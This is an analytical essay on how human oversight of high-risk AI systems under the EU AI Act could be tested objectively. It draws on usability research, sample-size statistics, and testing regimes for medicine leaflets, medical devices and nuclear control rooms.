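*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments comparing people working with AI to people or AI alone. On average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. An aid system might therefore help both an experienced official and the administration, while a newcomer using the same screen does worse than the system would alone.

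The same team's update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. AI agents did almost all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples, so some individual results may be wrong.

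For premise 1, the variation is more important than the averages. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that, for both comparisons, about 93% of the variation between results (I²) reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance in who took part. Some of those differences arise because one experiment measured speed and another measured accuracy or creativity, so the figure does not measure the influence of context alone. They also warn that readers can infer little from the averages about any particular application.

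The value of explanations, for example, depends on what the system is used for. The meta-analysis *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from AI that explained itself, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that seeing a model's formula made people worse at correcting its mistakes. Both findings can be true because the meta-analysis compares performance with and without AI, so it counts everything people gain by accepting good suggestions. In the experiment with meals, immediate explanations accompanied a rise in performance from 42% to 56% over all meals, but a fall from 49% to 8% on the meals the AI got wrong. An administration that wants faster and better decisions might reasonably buy that system, but an assessor checking whether officials can catch its errors should be alarmed by it.

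Explanations also vary in their effect on overreliance, reducing it in some of the earlier studies that Mastrianni and colleagues review and increasing it in others. The researchers suggest that explanations may work better on difficult or well-rewarded tasks, where reading them is worth the effort. If so, the same explanation might help someone assess a complicated application but have no effect when they are working through many simple ones.

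### Seconds or days

The time available changes what a good interface looks like. In the trauma experiment, clinicians listened to a spoken report of about a minute and a half, then had 30 seconds to finish their answers. Recommendations appeared when the report ended. In about a third of the decisions for which the display offered a recommendation (134 of 408), the clinicians had answered and moved on before they could see it.

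The 30-second wait that Buçinca and colleagues tested would have used up all of the clinicians' remaining time. Showing the recommendation earlier would let more clinicians see it, but the system would have to base it on incomplete information, and it might influence clinicians before they had formed their own judgement. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier experiments on this problem. In one, people saw the AI's prediction first, and those with less time were less likely to move away from it when it was wrong. In the other, people decided first, and those with less time were less likely to accept the AI's advice afterwards. Under time pressure, people seem to stick with whichever answer came first. In a third experiment, people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when the recommendation came first.

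A benefits official who has days to decide can work with a slower screen. Entering a provisional amount before seeing the proposed range might take the official one minute of a twelve-minute review. The official can also phone the family or put the file aside until a missing payslip arrives, so the screen should make it easy to suspend a case, an option that would be useless to a trauma team.

Having more time does not make every part of oversight easier. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests that people who oversee systems in real time, such as autonomous vehicles, may need to stay alert for long periods, while those who oversee hiring or credit scoring may need training in moral reasoning. A reaction-time test would suit the first group but would not measure the moral reasoning the second may need. Premise 1 is therefore true, and the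 right test depends on the context of use, as the quality of the interface does.

### Relative does not mean subjective

Premise 3 is mistaken because a judgement can depend on context without being a matter of opinion. The right dose of many drugs, for example, depends on the patient's weight. At 15 milligrams of paracetamol per kilogram, a child who weighs 20 kilograms needs 300 milligrams, and one who weighs 30 kilograms needs 450. Two doctors who use the same guideline and the same scales will still arrive at the same dose for each child.

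Design quality depends on both the interface and the context, so it cannot be determined from the interface alone, but it is not arbitrary once both are known. Even a reversal in the ranking of two designs can be a matter of fact. Based on the figures from the experiment with meals, forcing produces more correct answers overall only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. This threshold does not depend on anyone's tastes, and a larger experiment could show that it is wrong.

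Ergonomists have long worked on this basis. The first edition of their standard, ISO (1998), included examples of how to specify a context of use, measure usability and write usability requirements. Its introduction ties usability to a particular context and recommends measuring it through users' performance and satisfaction. Ergonomists evidently did not think that making context part of the definition ruled out measurement.

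Doctors agree on what paracetamol is for, but people disagree about what oversight should achieve, for example how many false alarms one more caught error is worth. No experiment will settle this disagreement about which result is good enough, but both sides can still agree on how many wrong awards an official caught.

### How far the provider can know the context

The remaining premise, premise 2, is harder to answer. A company in Madrid cannot visit every office that will use its aid system in the next ten years. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a paper critical of the phrase "human in the loop", distinguishes the influences on oversight that system design creates from those that arise in the workplace. The timing of the work and the overlap between human and machine tasks arise in the workplace. Who takes part and who controls what depend on both design and the workplace.

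The provider can narrow the range of workplaces itself, because the intended purpose it declares covers the context and conditions of use. It does not have to show that its interface works everywhere, only where it says people should use it. For the aid system, a useful declaration might read:

> This interface is for officials who have at least one year's experience of the benefit rules and four hours of training on the system, review no more than 40 applications a day, and have the family's documents open beside the proposal.

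A tester could set up a trial from this description, but not from "for use by public administrations".

Providers have a reason to describe an ideal office, since an interface will perform best with rested experts and few files. Two parts of the Act limit this. Sales material helps define the intended purpose, so a provider that declares 40 applications a day cannot safely advertise 100. The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, so its tests should include officials who skip documents when there is a backlog. The word "reasonably" leaves room for dispute, though it covers a busy January and probably excludes a flood that closes half the region's offices.

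Cases are harder when a deployer changes something after the purchase. Suppose an administration loses half its officials, and each of the rest now reviews 80 applications in an eight-hour day. The time for each application falls from twelve minutes to six. The administration might also replace experienced officials with temporary staff, or cut the training from four hours to a video. In each case, the earlier test results no longer apply, even though the interface is the same.

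*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* leaves open how often to repeat tests and whether a change of personnel should prompt a repeat. A declared context of use gives a partial answer. An administration that replaces a team with people who do not fit the users described in that context is outside the conditions of the test and should not rely on the old results, whereas replacing one trained official with another who fits the description changes little.

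A provider can also test an interface under more than one set of conditions. In the following invented example, each official reviews a set of applications with 20 planted errors, at two speeds. The figures show the average number of errors caught.

| | 40 applications a day | 80 applications a day |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced officials | 16 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| New officials | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

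When the workload doubles, experienced officials miss three more errors and new officials miss seven more. The provider could improve the screen or tell deployers not to give new officials more than 40 applications. The administration would then know the risk of ignoring that limit. People would still have to decide whether 12 out of 20 is acceptable, but both sides could base their arguments on the same result.

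This approach soon becomes expensive. Five factors with three levels each, such as low, medium and high workload, produce 243 combinations. Testing each combination with 30 different people would require 7,290 participants. The provider therefore has to choose which combinations to test, and it will sensibly concentrate on those that seem most dangerous, such as new staff under heavy workloads.

Some factors are also difficult to put into a declaration. Several clinicians in the trauma study worried that overruling the AI could cause distrust in their team or have legal consequences. One surgical resident expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI in a real emergency. An override button might therefore go unused in a hospital whose managers do not defend such decisions, even if it works well in one whose managers do. A provider can count applications per day, but a condition such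 as "for use in organisations with supportive managers" would be hard to check.

Most importantly, a declaration covers only the factors the provider thought of. The designers of the kidney alert could reasonably have described its context as hospital patients with acute kidney injury, and all six hospitals would have matched that description. Testing the alert at only one hospital would not have revealed the difference in deaths.

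## What an objective assessment would require

Once a provider has declared a context of use, a tester knows where to test the interface, but the result may still not be objective. People who call interface quality subjective may be making any of four complaints, each of which needs a different remedy: that nobody has set criteria, that two experts would disagree, that a second test would give a different result, or that the score has little to do with safety.

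### Four meanings of "objective"

An objective assessment could have to meet any of these demands:

- The assessor works from criteria fixed beforehand and cannot move the pass mark after seeing the result.
- Different assessors who look at the same evidence reach the same verdict.
- Anyone who repeats the test gets the same result, within a known margin.
- The measure tracks the risk the law cares about, so interfaces with better scores really do let fewer harmful errors through.

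Researchers call agreement and repeatability forms of reliability, and they call the link to the real risk validity.

Suppose an auditor checks whether the aid system has a stop button. Article 14 mentions such a button, so the criterion existed before the audit. Any two auditors will agree on whether the button is there, and a repeat check next month will give the same result. But the check provides almost no evidence of oversight, because it does not show whether an official would use the button if the system began proposing absurd amounts. The button may be three menus deep, or officials may avoid it because they fear it will also halt payments to families who already receive aid. A readability score has the same weakness, because a warning can get the same score every time and still be wrong.

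Software that reviews interfaces can be so consistent that this weakness is easy to overlook. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025), researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o look for usability flaws in several independent sessions. Its verdicts on whether a flaw existed matched in 82–85% of cases. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was about 0.5, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers caution that consistency does not imply correctness. A model would be perfectly consistent if it missed the same unlabelled payment range in every session.

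An assessment can also be valid without being reliable. A benefits official with twenty years' experience may correctly sense that a screen will mislead newcomers. But another expert may not share that hunch, and a provider could hardly contest it. Validity protects the families and the patients, while fixed criteria, agreement and repeatability mainly protect providers from arbitrary treatment.

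### What EU standardisation demands

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025) 3871, asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. Where applicable, these must include testing procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for assessing compliance. The standards bodies could omit these elements by judging them inapplicable, but the request also describes harmonised standards as performance-based, which suits a test of what overseers can actually do.

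The standards bodies' own rules are stricter. CEN-CENELEC's *Drafting homegrown European Standards for citation in the Official Journal*, a guide for the committees that write standards, permits only requirements that someone can verify. It bars phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective. A committee therefore could not require "appropriate human-machine interface tools" in a standard. The guide also forbids committees to repeat legal requirements as requirements of the standard, so they could not copy the phrase from Article 14.

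Committees must also complete a checklist for harmonised standards. One item requires tests that are "reproducible and appropriate" and can demonstrate compliance with the law in an objectively verifiable way. Another requires text clear enough to leave "no room for arbitrary choices". CEN-CENELEC's *Improving OJEU citation* (2026), a presentation for committee officers, lists failures on both points among the main reasons for non-compliant drafts between January 2024 and November 2025. Committees evidently find these rules hard to follow even outside AI. The items deal mostly with reliability, though the word "appropriate" and the link to the legal requirement also concern validity.

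The presentation's example of a clear requirement is that a slicing machine "shall not exceed an emission sound pressure level of 70 dB(A)". Anyone with a sound meter can check this, but no instrument measures whether an interface is appropriate.

The gap is narrower than it looks, though. A slicer's noise also depends on context, such as what it is cutting and how far away the microphone is, so a noise test has to fix those conditions. Human perception is even built into the unit, because the "(A)" stands for a weighting of frequencies based on how loud people judge them to be. The slicer has an agreed procedure and an agreed number, and the interface so far has neither. A comparable requirement for the aid system might read:

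> Officials who match the declared users shall reject at least 90% of the planted errors listed in Annex B when they review applications at the declared workload.

The 90% figure is invented, but a committee could write such a requirement and an assessor could check it. According to CEN-CENELEC, however, standards must set requirements for products, not for the competence or resources of particular economic operators. A standard therefore probably could not require an administration to employ experienced officials, but it could require the provider to test the screen on the kind of officials it has declared.

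Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that general standards cannot set performance thresholds that are meaningful across all sectors. They propose that general standards define the test methods and that profiles for particular uses, such as clinical decision support, set the thresholds.

Section 2.5 of the 2025 request does not provide for such profiles. It consists of two general sentences, which ask for specifications on human oversight that cover everything in Article 14. The request describes this section as laying down specific requirements for sector-specific standards on human oversight, but the section contains none.

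The announcement is probably left over from the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), where it also appears. In section 2.5 of that draft, the Commission asked for oversight measures specific to certain AI systems, where justified. In 2025 it dropped that passage but kept the equivalent one for accuracy, in section 2.6. Committees may still write sector-specific rules on oversight, but the 2025 request contains no instructions for doing so, and it is unclear who will supply the numbers.

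According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, standards may be unable to prescribe oversight measures for every system. They should instead set out procedures for choosing, implementing and testing these measures, with verifiable outcomes and clear criteria for testing how well the measures reduce risk, "involving natural persons as required". This comes close to calling for tests with real users, although "as required" leaves open when a provider needs them.

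A procedural standard could let each provider set its own pass mark in advance, but the provider could then choose an easy one. CEN-CENELEC's guide gives a standard that lets its users decide on the specification as an example of contradicting EU law. Under the Commission's request, however, standards should offer a range of solutions from which manufacturers choose to suit the intended purpose. A committee could satisfy both by fixing the test and the pass mark, at least for each type of use, and letting the provider choose the interface design.

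### How far usability experts agree

The cheapest way to assess an interface is to have an expert evaluate it. In a heuristic evaluation, the expert checks each screen against general principles, such as using words the user knows. In a cognitive walkthrough, the expert works through a task and asks what a user would understand at each step. In a thinking-aloud study, the expert watches people use the interface while they say what they are thinking.

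Experts who use these methods find markedly different problems in the same interface. Researchers call this the evaluator effect. They usually measure agreement between two evaluators by dividing the number of problems both found by the number at least one found. If one expert lists ten problems with the aid system, another lists eight and three appear on both lists, agreement is 3 ÷ 15, or 20%.

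*The evaluator effect* (2003), a review of eleven studies by Hertzum and Jacobsen, found that average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. None of the three evaluation methods it covered was consistently better than the others. Experienced evaluators and novices both disagreed among themselves, about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

Evaluators disagree partly because they often look at different things. Sauro, in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, collected 33 results from the literature and found a median agreement of 27%. Where evaluators had watched the same participants, the median was 59%.

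But much disagreement remains even then. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Of the 93 problems they found, only 20% were reported by all four evaluators, and 46% by just one. For the later *What you get is what you see* (2014), Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen gave recordings of test sessions to 19 experienced professionals. The nine who analysed moderated sessions each reported, on average, a third of the problems their group found, and only half of those that at least one of them considered critical or serious.

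The same professionals also disagreed about severity. Of the problems that more than one of the nine reported, 24% were rated critical by one person and minor by another. For a market surveillance authority, this is more troubling than the differences between their lists, because the authority would use severity to decide whether a flaw in the pump's display calls for a note in the manual or a withdrawal from the market.

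Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute the effect to vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem. A standard could make all three clearer, for instance by having every assessor use the same tasks and assess the interface against the five abilities in Article 14. Hertzum and Jacobsen do not think the effect can be eliminated, and they recommend using several evaluators.

Sauro adds that agreement may not be the goal, since evaluators with different perspectives find more problems between them. That is a good reason for a provider to show a draft screen to five experts, but it doesn't justify a notified body refusing a certificate on one expert's word, because another expert might well have passed the same screen.

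### Expert review against tests with users

Watching users does not solve the problem by itself. Rolf Molich, a Danish usability consultant, organised a series of Comparative Usability Evaluations, in which professional teams independently evaluated the same product. In the first, four teams found 162 problems in a calendar program, and only one was on all four lists.

In the fourth, 17 leading teams examined the booking website of a New York hotel. Eight used expert review and nine ran tests with users. *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing* (Lauesen and Musgrove, 2005) compared the results. Musgrove first had to reduce about 600 problem reports to 145 distinct problems, which also required judgement. For example, when two teams reported unreadable text on two different screens, she counted one problem.

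| Who reported the problem | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of team | 72 |
| Only teams that tested with users | 39 |
| Only expert reviewers | 34 |

The experts therefore missed 39 of the 111 problems found in user tests, or 35%, and reported 34 that no user test had confirmed. The teams that tested with users also disagreed among themselves, so either method may have missed some problems by chance rather than because it was weaker. Lauesen and Musgrove calculated that, by chance alone, about 29 of the 54 problems reported by only one team would have come from user tests and 25 from experts. The actual numbers were 24 and 30. Overall, they found no significant difference between the two methods.

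That result applies to top experts who could try out a finished website. For early mock-ups, Lauesen and Musgrove expect reviewers to miss about half of the real problems and to report about as many false ones. A review of design sketches therefore gives a provider much weaker evidence than a review in which reviewers work through real applications on the finished screen.

Assessors have to interpret what happened when they list an interface's problems, whether or not a user was present. They have much less to interpret when they count how many officials confirmed a wrong amount.

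### When teams measure performance

*Rent a Car in Just 0, 60, 240 or 1,217 Seconds?* (Molich, Chattratichart and colleagues, 2010) describes Molich's eighth comparison, which tested this kind of counting. Fifteen professional teams measured people's performance on the same five tasks on the website of the car rental company Budget. For the first task, renting a car at Boston airport, the teams reported typical times from 108 to 451 seconds and success rates from 21% to 98%.

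At first sight these numbers are no better than the experts' lists. However, much of the spread has causes that a stricter procedure would remove:

- Three teams let participants judge for themselves whether they had succeeded, and reported success rates of 21%, 34% and 65%. In the nine teams where a moderator checked, the rates were between 60% and 98%.
- One team's remote testing tool recorded a rental that took zero seconds. In all, 22 of that team's 57 times were below 50 seconds, which the teams considered impossible even for a practised expert.
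- Some teams recruited friends, students or colleagues, and some European teams used participants whose first language was not English.
- One team discouraged participants from thinking aloud and reported a time of 134 seconds. Another asked them to think aloud and reported 451.

Chance alone cannot explain the difference between those last two teams, because their 95% confidence intervals, 123–143 and 328–574 seconds, are far apart. It is less certain that thinking aloud was the cause, since the teams also had different participants.

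Six teams agreed reasonably well on all five tasks, and two more did so on all but the first. Molich and colleagues warn that the comparison was not a scientific experiment, and they gave up their original aim of finding out whether usability measurements are reproducible. They found only that teams with similar methods often reached similar results. For the aid system, this suggests that a standard should specify who takes part, what they may consult, who checks the answers and which results the tester may discard.

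The comparison also showed how evaluators can disagree when nobody has fixed the criterion. Budget advertised "Rent a car in just 60 seconds", and the teams had to say whether their data supported this. Four teams found the slogan acceptable or defensible, although the typical times in their own tests were between 148 and 210 seconds. One of the four argued that renting a car in under 60 seconds was theoretically possible. Other teams suggested replacing the 60 with figures from 90 to 240.

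Better measurements would not have ended this disagreement, because it concerned whether the slogan promised a typical time or the best possible one. A provider and an authority could argue in the same way about whether officials "can" detect wrong amounts, unless someone has specified how many officials, how often and under what workload.

The scoring rules need the same care. Suppose the aid system proposes €600 where the correct amount is €400, and an official lowers it to €580. The official has noticed something but corrected only a tenth of the error. A tester who decides only after the test whether this counts as catching the error can shift the result in either direction.

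### How many users a test needs

Even a perfectly run test with few users proves little. Suppose a provider asks 15 doctors to halt the insulin pump safely and all 15 succeed. If the true failure rate among such doctors is p, the probability that 15 doctors all succeed is (1 − p)¹⁵. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

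p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

The provider can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 18% of doctors would fail.

To show that the failure rate is below 5%, the provider needs enough users that a run without failures would be unlikely at a rate of 5%. This means finding the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is no more than 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

So the test needs 59 users with no failures. The table shows how many users are needed for other limits, and for tests in which one user fails.

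| Failure rate to rule out | Users needed if none fails | Users needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

A test with 15 users, a common size for medical devices, is good at revealing serious flaws. If a flaw affects one user in five, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of the 15 will encounter it. But passing a test that can find common flaws does not prove that failures are rare.

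A strict test can also fail a good interface. If 2% of doctors would fail to halt the pump, the interface comfortably meets a 5% limit, but there is only a 30% chance that all 59 users in a test would halt it. A provider that wants a better chance of passing has to pay for a larger test that tolerates a few failures. It must set the number of users and the number of failures allowed in advance, because the calculation no longer holds if it keeps adding users until the result looks good.

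Testing the same people repeatedly provides less information than testing new people, because a doctor who does not understand the halt function, for example, will probably fail every time. Statisticians account for this by dividing the number of results by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. If 15 doctors complete four trials each and ρ is 0.3, their 60 results provide about as much information as 60 ÷ 1.9, or 32, independent ones.

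Overseers will miss some errors in most tests of oversight. Suppose 60 officials each review a file with one planted error and 48 catch it. The catch rate is 80%, but with 60 people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 88%. If a standard required a catch rate of at least 75%, the aid system would pass on the measured rate but fail if the whole range had to be above 75%. Two careful assessors with the same data could therefore reach opposite verdicts unless the standard specifies whether to use the measured rate or the range.

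The same arithmetic limits what "reproducible" can mean. If two laboratories each tested 60 officials and the true catch rate was 80%, their results could easily differ by 10 percentage points, and occasionally by 14 or more, even if neither made a mistake. Bisconti and Galisai face a similar difficulty with AI models, which can give different outputs for the same input. They suggest defining reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation, a definition that works equally well for people, and having laboratories report the variation they observe.

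### Choosing the pass mark

None of these calculations can determine whether a provider should aim for 10%, 5% or 1%. An invented example shows why. An administration handles 10,000 aid applications a year, and the system proposes a wrong amount in 2% of them, or 200. With the current screen, officials catch 80% of the errors, so 40 families receive a wrong award. A second screen makes officials enter their own amount before they see the proposal. It raises the catch rate to 95%, which leaves 10 wrong awards, but adds six minutes to every application.

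The second screen prevents 30 wrong awards a year and takes 1,000 hours of officials' time, or about 33 hours for each wrong award prevented. A trial can establish these figures, but not whether preventing a wrong award is worth 33 hours of work, especially if the administration has no spare staff and other families would have to wait longer for their money.

The catch rate also counts all errors equally, so a €20 overpayment counts as much as an award that leaves a family unable to pay the rent. A tester can give the second error more weight, but then has to decide how much more. The tester also has to decide how much difference between groups is fair, since a pass mark of 90% overall would allow officials to miss far more of the errors that affect single parents than of those that affect other families. The 95% confidence level is a choice too. Raising it to 99% would make it harder for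 a bad interface to pass by luck, but a test without failures would then need 90 users instead of 59.

Bisconti and Galisai likewise say that the tolerance for error depends on the field's risks, its regulation and society's expectations. They point out that a miss rate people accept in content moderation would be unacceptable in a medical diagnostic tool.

The same is true of other product requirements. No acoustic measurement shows that the noise limit for a slicing machine should be 70 decibels rather than 65 or 75. Someone weighed the comfort and hearing of nearby workers against the cost of a quieter machine. Once the limit is in a standard, an inspector can apply it without agreeing with the reasons for it or even knowing them.

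Who chooses the thresholds matters more. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but it does not specify the values. Unless a standard does, the company that sells the aid system will choose its own thresholds and, under internal control, decide whether the system meets them. The officials who use the system and the families who depend on it may judge the seriousness of a wrong award quite differently, but they have no formal part in choosing the thresholds.

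## How other regulated fields test interfaces and instructions

Some regulators already rely on tests with users to judge interfaces and instructions. To sell a medicine in the European Union, a drug company must show that patients can use the leaflet in the box. Medical device manufacturers test finished interfaces on doctors, nurses or patients, and nuclear companies test control rooms with real crews in a simulator. The procedures differ most in how they account for participants who make mistakes.

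### A reader test with a pass mark

Since 2005, EU law has required package leaflets to "reflect the results of consultations with target patient groups". The law doesn't specify a method, but the European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) describes a test that companies may use. The guideline is still current. *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026), from Croatia's medicines agency, HALMED, tells companies to read the guideline alongside the agency's own rules.

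The company first lists the key messages, such as how to take the medicine and which side effects are serious. It turns them into 12 to 15 questions and writes the correct answers in advance. The questions use different words from the leaflet and come in a different order, so that nobody can answer by matching phrases.

Participants should resemble future patients. The company has to leave out doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and should try to include people who find written information difficult. After a pilot with three to six people, an interviewer sees each participant alone for up to 45 minutes. The participant holds a full-colour mock-up of the leaflet, finds the relevant passage and explains in their own words what they would do. The interviewer notes where people get lost. The company corrects the leaflet and tests it on new people until a group of ten does well, then tests the same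 version on ten more.

To pass, 90% of participants must find the information, and 90% of those must show that they understand it. Suppose the leaflet for a daily tablet tells patients who forget a dose to leave it out and never to take two tablets together. The interviewer asks: "It is Tuesday morning and you notice that Monday's tablet is still in the pack. What do you do?" The correct answer is to take one tablet. Invented results might look like this:

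| Result | Participants |
|---|---|
| Found the passage and would take one tablet | 16 |
| Found the passage but would take two tablets | 2 |
| Did not find the passage | 2 |

Eighteen of the 20 found the passage, which is exactly 90%. Sixteen of those 18 understood it, which is 88.9% and just short of the required 90%. The question still passes, because 90% of 90% of 20 is 16.2, which the European Commission rounds down to 16 correct answers. With 15, it would fail, and the company would have to rewrite the passage.

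Each question has to pass separately, so a perfect score on how to store the tablets cannot make up for a poor one on double doses. The UK regulator's *User Testing Policy on Patient Information Leaflets for Parallel Importers* has the same rule, and adds that questions should test whether people know what to do with the information as well as where to find it.

However, the 16 successful readers can be different people for each question. In a test with 15 questions, four wrong answers per question add up to 60, or an average of three per participant. A leaflet can therefore pass even if every reader misunderstood three key messages.

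The pass mark is also the same for every question, although taking a double dose may be much more dangerous than storing tablets in a warm bathroom. With only 20 participants, the true share of patients who understand could be as low as 56% even when 16 answer correctly. The first group of ten counts towards the total only if it did well, which slightly inflates the result.

Even with a fixed number, the result depends on the tester's judgement. *Lesbarkeitsprüfungen von Packungsbeilagen* (2008) analysed test reports and found weaknesses in how companies chose questions, judged answers and calculated scores, though its author did not consider the analysis representative. Companies also often used mock-ups that hardly matched the printed leaflet.

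Outsiders can at least look for such weaknesses, because the company must send the authority its questions, the answers, the interviewer's notes and each version of the leaflet. This arrangement will probably remain after the EU's pharmaceutical reform. The compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps the duty to consult patients and submit the results, and it obliges authorities to refuse a medicine whose leaflet does not comply. The reform enters into force on 23 December 2026 and mostly applies from December 2028, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026).

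### From a use specification to a validation test

The main international standard on medical device interfaces is IEC 62366-1, *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2015). It sets out a process that starts long before the final test, and a 2020 amendment corrected details without fundamentally changing that process. The table uses invented examples to apply this process to the insulin pump, in the version where a doctor approves each dose.

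| Step | What the manufacturer does | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use specification | Describes the patients, users, surroundings and operating principle | Hospital doctors approve doses on a ward computer between other tasks |
| 2. Possible use errors | Studies the interface and the tasks for likely mistakes | A doctor takes an old glucose reading for a current one |
| 3. Hazards | Works out what could harm someone | Too much insulin |
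| 4. Hazard-related use scenarios | Describes each dangerous sequence of tasks and how severe the harm would be | The doctor opens the proposal, reads the old value and approves the dose, and the patient loses consciousness |
| 5. Selection | Chooses all scenarios for the final test, or the most severe | The old reading goes in, and a hard-to-find print button stays out |
| 6. Interface specification | Writes testable requirements for the interface | Every reading shows its time, and readings older than 15 minutes carry a warning |
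| 7. Evaluation plan | Decides who will take part and under what conditions | Practising diabetes doctors, with ward noise and interruptions |
| 8. Design and early tests | Builds the interface, tries it out and improves it | Two doctors overlook the warning, so the designers move it next to the dose |
| 9. Validation test | Tests the finished interface on the selected scenarios | Doctors who have never seen the pump work through the scenario with the old reading |

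The last step, which IEC calls summative evaluation, is meant to obtain "objective evidence" that people can use the interface safely. IEC evidently saw no conflict between objectivity and context, because the process begins by describing the context and the test has to reproduce it.

Two of the standard's rules would fill gaps in Article 14. The first requires manufacturers to prefer a safer design to a protective measure, and a protective measure to a warning, whereas the AI Act does not rank oversight measures. The second requires a manufacturer that relies on a warning to establish that the intended users can perceive it, understand it and act correctly on it. Under these rules, a provider of the aid system could not simply write "beware of automation bias" in the manual.

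Once a warning meets those conditions, IEC treats a user's conscious disregard of it as outside the manufacturer's control. The AI Act is stricter, because such behaviour can still be foreseeable misuse, which the provider has to consider.

IEC 62366-1 sets no pass mark like 16 out of 20. The manufacturer analyses the errors that occur in the validation test, improves the interface where necessary and practicable, and otherwise evaluates the remaining risk. IEC's *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2020) allows a manufacturer that has followed the process to presume that the device's usability is acceptable for safety, unless there is objective evidence to the contrary, which can come from monitoring after sale. The previous edition, IEC's *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2007), allowed this presumption only if the device had also met the acceptance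 criteria in the manufacturer's validation plan.

### Fifteen users, and a reason for every error

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, while other regulators that recognise the IEC standard name no figure, according to *What is an appropriate sample size?*, a chapter on testing medical devices. To meet the FDA's expectation, a test of a pump that doctors, nurses and patients all operate would need at least 45 participants.

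The number 15 comes from the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), which draws on an experiment by Laura Faulkner. She had 60 people use a web-based timesheet, then checked how many of the known problems smaller random groups of them would have revealed. Groups of 15 found 97% of the problems on average, and the least successful group found 90%.

The test has to cover every critical task, meaning one that could cause serious harm if the user performs it wrongly or not at all. FDA selects tasks by the severity of the harm because it considers the probability of a use error very difficult to determine, partly since manufacturers discover many errors only when someone watches people use the device. FDA does not use the test to estimate how often people make errors, for which 15 users would be far too few.

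Participants should get the same training as real users, and some time should pass between the training and the test, since people forget. They may consult the instructions, but nobody tells them to. The tester watches them, asks questions to check knowledge that can't be observed in use, and then interviews them about every error and near miss.

Suppose 14 of 15 doctors notice the old glucose reading and one approves the dose. A 93% success rate would comfortably pass a leaflet test, but under FDA's guidance the manufacturer has to find out why the fifteenth doctor went wrong. If the doctor says "I thought the time at the top was the time of the reading", the label is misleading, and the manufacturer should change it and test the change.

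People will still make some errors with almost any device. FDA accepts these errors only if the manufacturer can show that further changes to the design, instructions or training would not be possible or practicable, and that the benefits of the device outweigh the risk. A manufacturer cannot dismiss a serious error because only one person made it, or put off fixing it until the next version.

This approach addresses the actual danger more directly than a pass mark does, but it makes assessors less likely to agree. Anyone can check whether a result meets a minimum of 16, but the manufacturer and FDA may well disagree about whether another redesign would be "practicable", and two FDA reviewers might disagree too. For the aid system, a standard could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum catch rate and requiring an explanation for every serious error that officials missed.

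The guidance is not binding, but FDA lists it as final, and a later FDA draft is meant to complement it.

### Crews in a simulator

In 1979, a light went out on a control panel at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and operators took this to mean that a relief valve had closed. It meant only that the control system had sent the command to close the valve. The valve was stuck open, the reactor lost cooling water, and part of its core melted.

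The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews new control rooms against a guide, NUREG-0711, whose third revision dates from 2012. The guide's final test, integrated system validation, puts complete crews in a simulator that matches the real control room in layout, behaviour and data.

The company applying for the licence first chooses a sample of situations, which must include normal operation, equipment failures, accidents, and conditions that make mistakes more likely, such as high workload. The guide warns against filling the sample with textbook accidents, scenarios that are convenient to run, or scenarios in which the crew is bound to succeed. A provider testing the aid system could be similarly tempted to plant only errors that any official would spot.

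The company then recruits crews who resemble the plant's future staff and did not help design the control room. It measures how the plant behaves, how well the crews perform their tasks and understand the situation, and how heavy their workload is. It must state beforehand which measures decide whether the design passes and which only help explain the result. If a crew fails a deciding measure, the company must resolve the problem before the regulator accepts the design as validated.

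NUREG-0711 also recognises that the pass mark can come from an engineering limit (such as a temperature the reactor must not exceed), the performance of crews in an existing control room, a norm from other systems, or the judgement of experts. Comparison with an existing control room is especially useful where nobody can defend an absolute number. An administration might not know whether officials should catch 80% or 90% of wrong awards, but it could require them to catch at least as many with the new screen as with the old one.

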